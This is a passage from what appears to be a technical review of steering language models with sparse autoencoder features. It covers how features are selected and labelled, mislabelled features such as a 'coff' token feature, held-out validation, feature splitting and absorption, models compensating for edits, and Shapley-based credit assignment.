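Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores and measured how often the rest produced their listed tokens in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 appearances per text with all features to 1.1–1.4 with only those scoring above 0.9. Even a cut-off of 0.01, which removed about 60% of the features, raised the average by about 0.4. Removing the same number at random didn't help. However, the output score and this measure of success use the same 20 listed tokens, so some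 improvement was almost guaranteed.

AxBench is a fairer test because its judge rates the answers against separately written labels. The table shows the average overall score in Gemma 2 9B.

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
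| SAE features in the original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| LoRA in the original AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly what you get by comparing scores under their strictest filter with the original AxBench scores. But their own unfiltered features also scored well above the original ones, which they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with those unfiltered features, the strictest filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also removes the concepts whose features it rejects, while LoRA's score covers all the concepts. If the remaining concepts were easier, the comparison with LoRA makes the features look better than they are.

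Jørgensen and Hansen used the output score to test features' effects in their 2026 selection method, which came close to LoRA on several forums. They kept only features scoring above 0.001, a threshold they chose by looking at the distribution of scores. They left layer 17 and four of the eleven forums out of all tuning, which let them test the method on new material.

Yet Jørgensen and Hansen's features steered almost as well without this filter, which seems to contradict Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations are little help in predicting which features steer well. But the two teams measured activation differently. Jørgensen and Hansen checked whether a feature's activity tracks a topic across whole posts, while the input score measures overlap between particular tokens. Good activation evidence may therefore be more useful than the input score results suggest.

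#### Predicting the effect from the gradient

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* selects features by their predicted effect. Let $F(x)$ be a score for the output, such as the log probability of the right answer, and $\Delta(x)$ the vector that the edit adds. The predicted effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)\right]$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each entry of the residual stream. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ if the "coffee" logit depends on the first entry and $(0, 1)$ if it depends on the second. For the edit $(2, 0)$, the formula gives 2 or 0, as it should. It needs only one backward pass through the model per prompt, but it is a straight-line approximation and becomes less reliable for large edits.

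The team tested the gradient's predictions on four pairs of models and SAEs by setting single features to zero. When this changed the score, the gradient correctly predicted the direction in 91–97% of cases. Linear probes, which are fitted to activations, were right in only 17–35%. This is worse than chance, probably because a probe that uses only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there. The result is strong evidence for choosing features by their effect, but the experiment measured the probability of a known answer and didn't test any labels.

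### Labels written from outputs

Another solution is to write the label from the feature's effect in the first place. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compare three sources for a label:

- **MaxAct** uses the texts that activate the feature most, as most labels do.
- **VocabProj** uses the tokens at the top and bottom of the logit lens.
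- **TokenChange** turns the feature up on 32 random passages and uses the tokens whose logits change most.

In each case a language model turns the evidence into a short description.

The team tests a feature's description against its effect by steering the model with that feature and, separately, with two random ones. The model writes 12 short texts for each feature, at steering strengths that give the same KL divergence from the unedited model. A judge model then reads the description and picks the set of texts that fits it best, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

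For residual stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set for 49.2% of MaxAct labels, 56.5% of VocabProj labels and 54.9% of TokenChange labels. If the judge guesses whenever a label doesn't help, the MaxAct labels were informative for about 24% of features and the VocabProj labels for about 35%. But in GPT-2 small's residual stream, all three methods scored nearly the same, between 42.8% and 44.1%.

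MaxAct was generally better at describing which inputs activate a feature, and combining the methods usually worked best on both tests. One feature activated on texts about business and competition but promoted words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label would convey alone. Among 100 features whose MaxAct and VocabProj labels had both passed both tests, the two labels were similar in 41 cases, complementary in 23 and unrelated in 13. In the other 23, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the MaxAct label.

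The three-way choice is a fairly easy test. If the two random features were about tax law and football, the label "hot drinks" would probably be enough to identify a coffee feature. A label that passes is roughly right but may not be precise.

#### Intervention scoring

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measure how much easier it becomes to guess the label after reading the edited text. A language model reads a passage followed by the start of a sentence saying that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The intervention score is the average change in the log probability it gives to the label $z$:

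$$S = \mathbb{E}[\ln p(z \mid \text{edited text})] - \mathbb{E}[\ln p(z \mid \text{unedited text})]$$

If the probability of the label "reputation" rises from 0.001 to 0.008, the score is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. Paulo and colleagues compare features only at the same KL divergence, because a very strong edit can make a model repeat one word, and that output is trivial to label.

Real SAE features scored higher than features from an SAE with random weights, and real labels scored higher than shuffled ones. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, but its ordinary label scored only 0.6 on predicting which passages would activate it, where guessing scores about 0.5. Someone who judged features only by their activating texts would probably have discarded this feature.

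Each feature had two labels, one written from texts that activate it and one from the effect of editing it. The first was scored on how well it predicted active tokens, and the second was given an intervention score for how well it described the edit's effect. Across features, the two scores had a slight negative correlation. Because they evaluate different labels, this doesn't show that accurate activation-based labels are worse at predicting the effects of steering. It suggests that features with an obvious trigger are slightly less likely to have an obvious effect.

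### Coffee, coffins and similar features

Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, checking labels one feature at a time, and much of the replication worked. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the closer a sentence was to the topic. Turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Features for sadness, lists and phrases such as "would have" also behaved as their labels suggested.

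Other labels were inaccurate. A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". The team reduced the feature's activation and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unedited model wrote about a coffin, while the edited one used alternatives such as "casket" instead. Another feature, labeled as being about Morocco, was also active on "morsel" and "morals". A third, labeled as being about exposure to hazards, responded just as readily to exposure in photography.

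Steering is so sensitive to the layer and strength that testing a single setting can also be misleading. With a tennis feature at a strength of 1, the model's answer when asked for its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. Each setting produced only one sampled answer, so the weaker edit may have changed the sport to soccer by chance. The mismatch between label and effect is clearer for a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics". When asked for an example of a bird, the model answered with the American robin at strengths of 2, 5 and 10, and never the pigeon.

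Similar features were hard to tell apart by their labels. Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee, including one for cafés and one for coffee's cultural significance. For each label, the team chose ten terms that should suit it best, then compared the five features' activations on those terms. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five groups of terms, while random matching would give one on average. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but differed in when they were active and how they affected the output.

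*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) treats features that point in similar directions as fragments of one concept. Its method starts with features that rank high on activation statistics and adds others with similar directions. This raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, typically by about 1.2 percentage points. The small gain suggests that the splitting of concepts across features explains only a little of the difficulty, at least for the methods tested.

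Ronge and colleagues show that a feature's label can't be relied on just because it is plausible. They chose their examples rather than sampling features at random, so their study can't show how many labels are wrong.

Filtering features by output score removes part of this problem by discarding those that do almost nothing, which probably account for many disappointing results. But the filter doesn't check whether a feature's label is correct. The "coff" feature would probably pass, since steering with it clearly changes which words the model uses. Labeling the feature from its outputs would be more likely to reveal the mistake, because "coffin" might appear among the affected tokens. Filtering can also leave a researcher with no feature for the concept they need. Even a correct label may hold only at one steering strength, as with the disclaimer feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied.

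### Circular validation

Choosing features by their effects risks circular reasoning. If a researcher picks a feature because editing it produced more text about coffee, the same text can't confirm that the feature represents coffee.

Suppose a model mentions coffee in 10% of its answers, and a researcher tests 200 features that don't affect this rate. With 20 answers per feature, there is a 90% chance that at least one feature will have six or more answers that mention coffee. The researcher would see a rate of at least 30% and might label that feature "coffee". In new answers, the rate would fall back to 10%.

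A label written from edited outputs can seem more accurate than it is when checked against those same outputs. If three of the edited answers happen to mention Seattle, a language model may include Seattle in the label, and those answers will then seem to support it. Activation-based labels have a similar problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that MaxAct may have done well with human raters partly because its labels came from the same data the raters saw.

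A sound test needs both new prompts and a measure that wasn't used to choose the feature. Using new prompts solves the problem of features that scored well by luck, but not the problem of choosing and testing a feature with the same measure. In the first test by Arad and colleagues, using new prompts would still have meant counting the tokens that defined the output score.

#### A held-out test

A held-out test keeps some prompts aside until the researcher has made every choice:

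1. Divide the prompts into two parts before making any edit, and keep similar prompts together. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to measure their effects.
2. Use the first part to choose the feature, sign, strength and label. Write down what the label predicts, along with at least one rival label.
3. On the second part, generate answers from the unedited model, the edited model, and the model with several other features edited by the same amount.
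4. Ask a judge that has not seen the earlier outputs to rate all the answers without knowing which edit produced them.

The rival label matters because two labels can make the same prediction for most prompts, as the table shows for Ronge and colleagues' "coff" feature.

| Test | If the feature represents coffee | If it represents the token "coff" |
|---|---|---|
| Turn it up and ask for a favourite drink | More mentions of coffee | More mentions of coffee |
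| Turn it down and describe a funeral | "Coffin" stays as common as before | "Coffin" becomes rarer |
| Turn it down and ask how to make an espresso | "Espresso" becomes rarer | "Espresso" stays as common as before |

Repeatedly asking for favourite drinks wouldn't show which label is right. The funeral prompt can distinguish them, and the published answer supports the token label. But if that answer suggested the label in the first place, confirming it requires new prompts, such as a vampire story or a sentence about a king's coffers.

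Paulo and colleagues' procedure uses ten passages to write each label and 30 others to score it. Every passage ends at a token where the feature is naturally active, but steering usually turns a feature up where it would otherwise be inactive. A test of a label for steering should therefore include those contexts too.

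## Dividing a change among several features

Matched controls can show that an edit caused a change, and a held-out test can support the feature's label, but neither shows how much of the change is due to that feature. If the model still writes about coffee after a researcher turns off the coffee feature, the feature may be unimportant, or something else may carry the same content. If the model starts writing about coffee when the feature is turned up, the edit may work mainly by changing other features' activations.

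### Overlapping directions

An SAE has more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and moving the activity along one direction also moves it along others. In the toy SAE, the token $(3, 1)$ activates the first two features but not the third. Adding −5 times the second direction gives $(3, -4)$, for which the encoder returns 2.8, 0 and 1.2. The edit has turned the second feature off and the third on, and either change could explain a difference in the output.

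Duan used this kind of overlap, among other statistics, to predict how far an edit spreads. Running the encoder again on the edited activations shows which other features have changed.

### One concept in several features

A concept that has one feature in a small SAE can have several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L".

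To detect splits, they trained a classifier to recognise each letter from one feature, then from two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in SAEs that allowed fewer active features.

If a concept is split between a lowercase feature and an uppercase one, turning off only the lowercase feature would leave the capital letters unaffected, and a test on mixed text would measure only part of the concept's effect. The split is harder to notice when several features carry the same content on the same token. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant persona in chat models, describes this problem and adds that a model can recover information from other tokens after an edit removes it from one. In a preliminary check, removing a single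 feature rarely changed a behaviour already known to be tied to it.

But features with negligible individual effects don't always have a large effect together. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) tested 300 features one at a time for their effect on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and found only negligible effects. Steering with the 128 most promising features together lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points and made calibration slightly worse.

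### Absorption

Splitting can also leave a general feature with unexpected gaps. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". One would expect both to be active on "short". The SAE can save an activation by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off:

| Token | Active features without absorption | Active features with absorption |
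|---|---|---|
| "snake" | "Starts with S" | "Starts with S" |
| "short" | "Starts with S" and "short" | "Short", which now includes the direction for S |

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and prove that training can favour it. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of tokens with both properties, $p_{10}$ the share with only the general one, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Both versions rebuild the activity perfectly, but the average sum of activations is

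$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

If 5% of tokens are "short" and another 20% start with S, full absorption lowers this sum from 0.30 to 0.25. Templeton and colleagues' training penalty also multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's direction. Absorption makes the "short" direction longer, so this penalty falls less, to 0.27.

The "short" example comes from a real SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 recognised words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". Feature 1085, which is active on variants of "short", pointed about a fifth as closely towards S as feature 6510, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

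Chanin and colleagues found that setting feature 1085 to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than setting any other feature to zero. When they removed the S component from the feature's direction and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. This second test is useful more generally because it measures how much of a single feature's effect comes from one component of its direction.

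A researcher who tested feature 6510 on "short" would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the S direction for that word. Steering with feature 1085 might also make other words starting with S more likely, which the researcher wouldn't expect from its label.

Absorption occurred in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and one other feature clearly dominates. The evidence covers only spelling, so it doesn't show how often absorption affects concepts such as flattery or refusal.

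### Content outside the features

As in the toy SAE, part of a concept can remain in the reconstruction error after a researcher turns off its feature. If the model relies on that part, the test attributes too little of the concept's effect to the feature.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether the error is more than noise by predicting it from the original activity with a linear formula. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This suggests that SAEs consistently miss certain directions, some of which may be features they haven't learned. The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error both affected the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to their size.

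One solution is to assign the error its own share of the change. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) does this when tracing how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 components explained most of the model's performance on this task. Removing a few of them eliminated that performance even with all the errors left in place, so the errors could not make up for the missing features on this task.

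### Different SAEs, different features

The list of features also depends on the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random numbers used to initialise each SAE. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of a single feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

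Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had accurate labels, so they weren't all noise. SAEs that use ReLU with a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more closely than TopK SAEs did.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across SAEs are mostly responsible for reconstructing the model's activity and preserving its predictions. The others have little effect individually, but groups of them cover similar subspaces in each SAE. If one SAE has a single coffee feature and another divides the same subspace among three, the effect attributed to each feature will differ even though the model is the same. It is therefore worth repeating an important edit with a second SAE and comparing the effects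 of whole groups of features.

### How an edit spreads through later layers

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single features to zero in small Pythia models and encoded the next layer with another TopK SAE. The set of active features changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that switched on or off accounted for at least about three quarters of the squared change in activations.

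Much of this turnover comes from the TopK rule. These SAEs keep only the 16 or 32 highest scores, so a small change can push one feature below the cutoff and another above it. In a ReLU SAE, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change. Li also found that the switching features, once decoded, implied a larger change than the one measured in the model's own activity. Counting changed features can therefore exaggerate how far an edit spreads.

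The edit's effect can still persist through many layers. Morise steered at layer 16 and measured how closely the feature activity matched that of a set of target texts. At layers 20 to 31, the match still varied smoothly with steering strength and was best at about the same strength as at layer 16.

The same effect is easy to count twice when one feature acts through another. Suppose turning up feature A activates feature B in a later layer, and B then raises mentions of coffee by 10 percentage points. Blocking either feature would remove all 10 points, so adding the two results would give 20 points, double the actual effect.

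### Measuring an edit by the features in its text

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measure which features an edit brings into the finished text. They then use the results to build better steering vectors. For Gemma 2 2B, they used an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12:

1. Generate texts with and without the steering vector, using 896 texts of 32 tokens for each feature tested.
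2. Run the texts back through the model up to layer 12 and encode the activity with the SAE.
3. Average each feature's activation over all tokens, then subtract the average for the unsteered texts. This gives the effect $y$, with one number per feature.
4. Repeat this for 50,000 vectors taken from a larger SAE. Choose each vector's strength so that it raises the model's prediction loss by 0.5.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the effect of any vector $x$ of length one: $\hat y = xM + b$.
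6. To target feature $j$, combine two directions and rescale the result to length one:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

The column $M_j$ is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature $j$. The constant $b$ represents changes that most steering vectors cause, and the second term counteracts them.

The team measured one feature that is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years. However, a feature with no clear meaning that is active on 45% of tokens rose more than three times as much as any other measured feature, so the biggest change isn't always the most informative.

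The team then steered the model towards nine topics. GPT-4o-mini rated each text for how well it matched the topic and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives each method's score at its best steering strength. The last column uses the standard least-squares solution of the linear model, which is meant to raise the target feature and leave all the others unchanged.

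| Topic | Feature's own direction | Difference in means | Targeted vector | Least-squares solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Wedding | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Praise | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Christianity | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Average of all nine | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Average in Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 | Not reported |

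The targeted vector beat the feature's own direction on all nine topics in the smaller model and on eight in the larger one, so a feature's direction is often not the best way to produce that feature's content. The targeted vector's advantage over the difference in means, a simpler method, was less consistent in the larger model, where the simpler method did better on four topics and tied on one.

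Part of the improvement may come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Steering with only the second term of the formula raised the coherence rating, and at high strength it put a proper noun in almost every text. Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judge may rate texts with proper nouns as more coherent.

The linear model was good enough to find a useful direction for one feature, but the poor least-squares results show that it was not good enough to cancel thousands of side effects at once. The successful formula avoids some changes in other features without directly penalising them, because vectors that disturb many features reach the loss limit at a lower strength, which makes their measured effects smaller.

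A linear model also can't represent interactions, because it predicts that the effect of two vectors together is the sum of their separate effects, apart from the constant. It doesn't predict that the effect will change in kind at high strength either, as it did for London, where the texts narrowed to fashion shows and art exhibitions. Finally, the method can target only features that the SAE contains. The SAE for the larger model had no feature specific to London, so the team had to combine three broader ones.

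### When the model compensates

Later layers can partly undo an edit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another often made up for some of the loss. They also found that late layers normally lower the logit of the most likely token. Suppose a feature adds 4 to the logit for "coffee" and a later layer responds by subtracting 1. Removing the feature also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3.

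*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation after removing single attention heads, which are parts of a layer. The compensation was incomplete, noisy and different for each head, so a researcher can't correct for it with a fixed percentage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats removal as one size of edit among many and notes that setting a component to zero can take it outside its normal range. The compensation after complete removal may therefore be a poor guide to the compensation after a smaller edit.

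#### Returning to the topic mid-answer

A model can also compensate for an edit in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models with features unrelated to the question. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability, and kept a feature for body positions turned up throughout its response. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

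The team used 38 requests for explanations and set each feature's strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model split each answer into attempts wherever the tested model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers and improved in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models restarted in at most 1.2% and improved in less than 1%. Size may explain the difference, but the models also differ in architecture and training.

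The team then looked for features that might be involved by comparing answers paired with the right question to answers paired with the wrong one. They found 26 features whose activity differed. The table shows the effect of setting these features to zero in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 associated features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
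| Steering, 26 matched random features set to zero | Not reported | 4.2% |
| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the drop from 3.8% to 2.8% would be about 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The comparison with random features makes it unlikely that general disturbance caused the drop, which also appeared on 20 new prompts. But most of the restarts remained, so these features account for only part of the behaviour.

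The model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart, because off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. When the team gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. It also succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for the steered model, so steering makes recovery harder.

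McKenzie and colleagues also tested why the model stays on topic afterwards. Steered continuations scored 8.7 with no help, 30.4 after a relevant passage of the same length, and 54.5 after a natural restart. They conclude that relevant text explains only about half of the recovery. Some of the remaining gap may come from selection, because the test included only natural restarts that had already led to a better answer.

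A single score for a whole answer combines the edit's initial effect with any later recovery. Explicit recoveries are too rare to change the average much, since they could lower the share of off-topic answers by at most 3.8 percentage points. But the judge didn't count answers that drifted back to the topic without an explicit correction. Scoring the beginning and end of each answer separately would show both kinds of recovery.

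### Three ways to assign credit

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. Suppressing feature A or feature B alone changes nothing, but suppressing both lowers accuracy to 70%. This would happen if either feature could supply the information the model needs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results suggest a similar pattern, since practical answers stayed intact until they suppressed three features together.

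There are three common ways to divide the 10 points:

- **Testing each feature alone** credits A and B with 0. This is the right answer for someone who plans to edit only one of them, but it misses the joint effect entirely.
- **Leaving one out** starts with both features suppressed and restores one. Restoring either recovers all 10 points, so each gets 10. This correctly shows that the joint edit needs both parts, but the credits add up to twice the total.
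- **The Shapley value** averages what each feature adds over every order of suppressing them. If A comes first, it adds 0 and B adds 10. If B comes first, the numbers are reversed. Each feature therefore gets 5.

For $n$ features, let $v(S)$ be the loss from suppressing the set $S$. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) gives the Shapley value of feature $i$ as

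$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=k}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the inner sum covers all sets of $k$ features that don't include $i$. The credits always add up to the total effect, which *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) calls additivity.

Credits that add up to the total change may not describe the mechanism. The second column of the table below shows a model that needs both features, so removing either one does as much damage as removing both.

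| | Either feature is enough | Both features are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from suppressing A or B alone | 0 | 10 |
| Loss from suppressing both | 10 | 10 |
| Credit from testing each alone | 0 each | 10 each |
| Credit from leaving one out | 10 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 5 each | 5 each |

The Shapley value is the same in both cases, but anyone choosing a feature to edit would need to know which case applies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly criticizes the values for giving little information about models whose effects don't simply add up. With only two features, it is better to report all the losses.

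Shapley values also depend on how the SAE divides the concept. Suppose a larger SAE splits A into two features, and any one of the three features is now enough to preserve the information. Each gets 3.3 points, so B's credit falls from 5 to 3.3 although the model has not changed. Treating the two parts of A as one group keeps B's credit at 5.

Real features overlap in their effects. On McKenzie and colleagues' new prompts, setting all 26 features to zero reduced successful restarts by 30% to 45%. Zeroing only the features more active on off-topic text gave a reduction in the same range, as did zeroing only those more active on relevant text. If the effects added up, zeroing both groups would have reduced restarts by at least 60%. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model of cell biology. For all 20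 pairs of related SAE features, removing both had less effect than the sum of the separate effects.

### The cost of exact credit and the gradient shortcut

Computing exact Shapley values requires a separate edit for every possible set of features. For 26 features, that is about 67 million sets, each with its own batch of generated answers. A researcher can instead estimate the values from randomly chosen orders of adding the features to the edit, but 200 orders would still take about 5,000 different edits.

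Gradients require much less computation. *SAGE* (2024) explains that two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all its components on a prompt. But these linear estimates can completely miss a joint effect.

In the example where either feature is enough, let $a$ and $b$ be the activations as shares of their normal values, and suppose accuracy is

$$70 + 10\min(1,\ a + b)$$

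Normally $a + b = 2$, so a small reduction in either feature has no effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the estimate for suppressing both features is 0 instead of 10. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addresses this problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path from the normal values to zero. The gradients are 0 for the first half of the path and 10 for the second, so each feature gets 5. This requires a separate gradient calculation for each step along the path.

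How quickly the gradient shortcut fails depends on what it is used to predict. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gradients correctly predicted whether steering would raise or lower the score for 753 of 756 selected pairs of features and tasks at two standard deviations, and for 712 at ten. But direction is easier to predict than size, and the team had used gradients to select these pairs.

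Li tested predictions of how the next layer's features would change. When Li set one feature to zero in a Pythia model, the usual gradient estimate had a typical error of 74% of the true change. Most of this error came from ignoring features that switch on or off. Reapplying the TopK rule to the estimate reduced the error to 12%. When the edit lowered the activation by only 10%, both estimates had small errors. But the corrected estimate was worse at predicting the model's choice of verb form, so predicting feature changes more accurately doesn't guarantee a better prediction of the output.

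Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared Shapley-based scores, integrated gradients and simple gradients for 116 features in GPT-2 small. On a nonlinear classifier of film reviews, the methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured steering effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods reliably predicted the direction of those effects.

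The attribution methods explained the classifier's verdict, but the steering test measured whether GPT-2 favoured "wonderful" or "awful". The two could depend on different features, which put the attribution methods at a disadvantage. The result is still a realistic warning, because researchers often choose features with a classifier and then use them to steer the model.

Gradients are therefore most useful for deciding which edits to try. A researcher with 26 candidate features could sort them into four groups by similar direction and predicted effect, then test all 16 combinations of groups at the intended strength. With so few combinations, the researcher can generate real answers for each one and calculate exact Shapley values for the groups.
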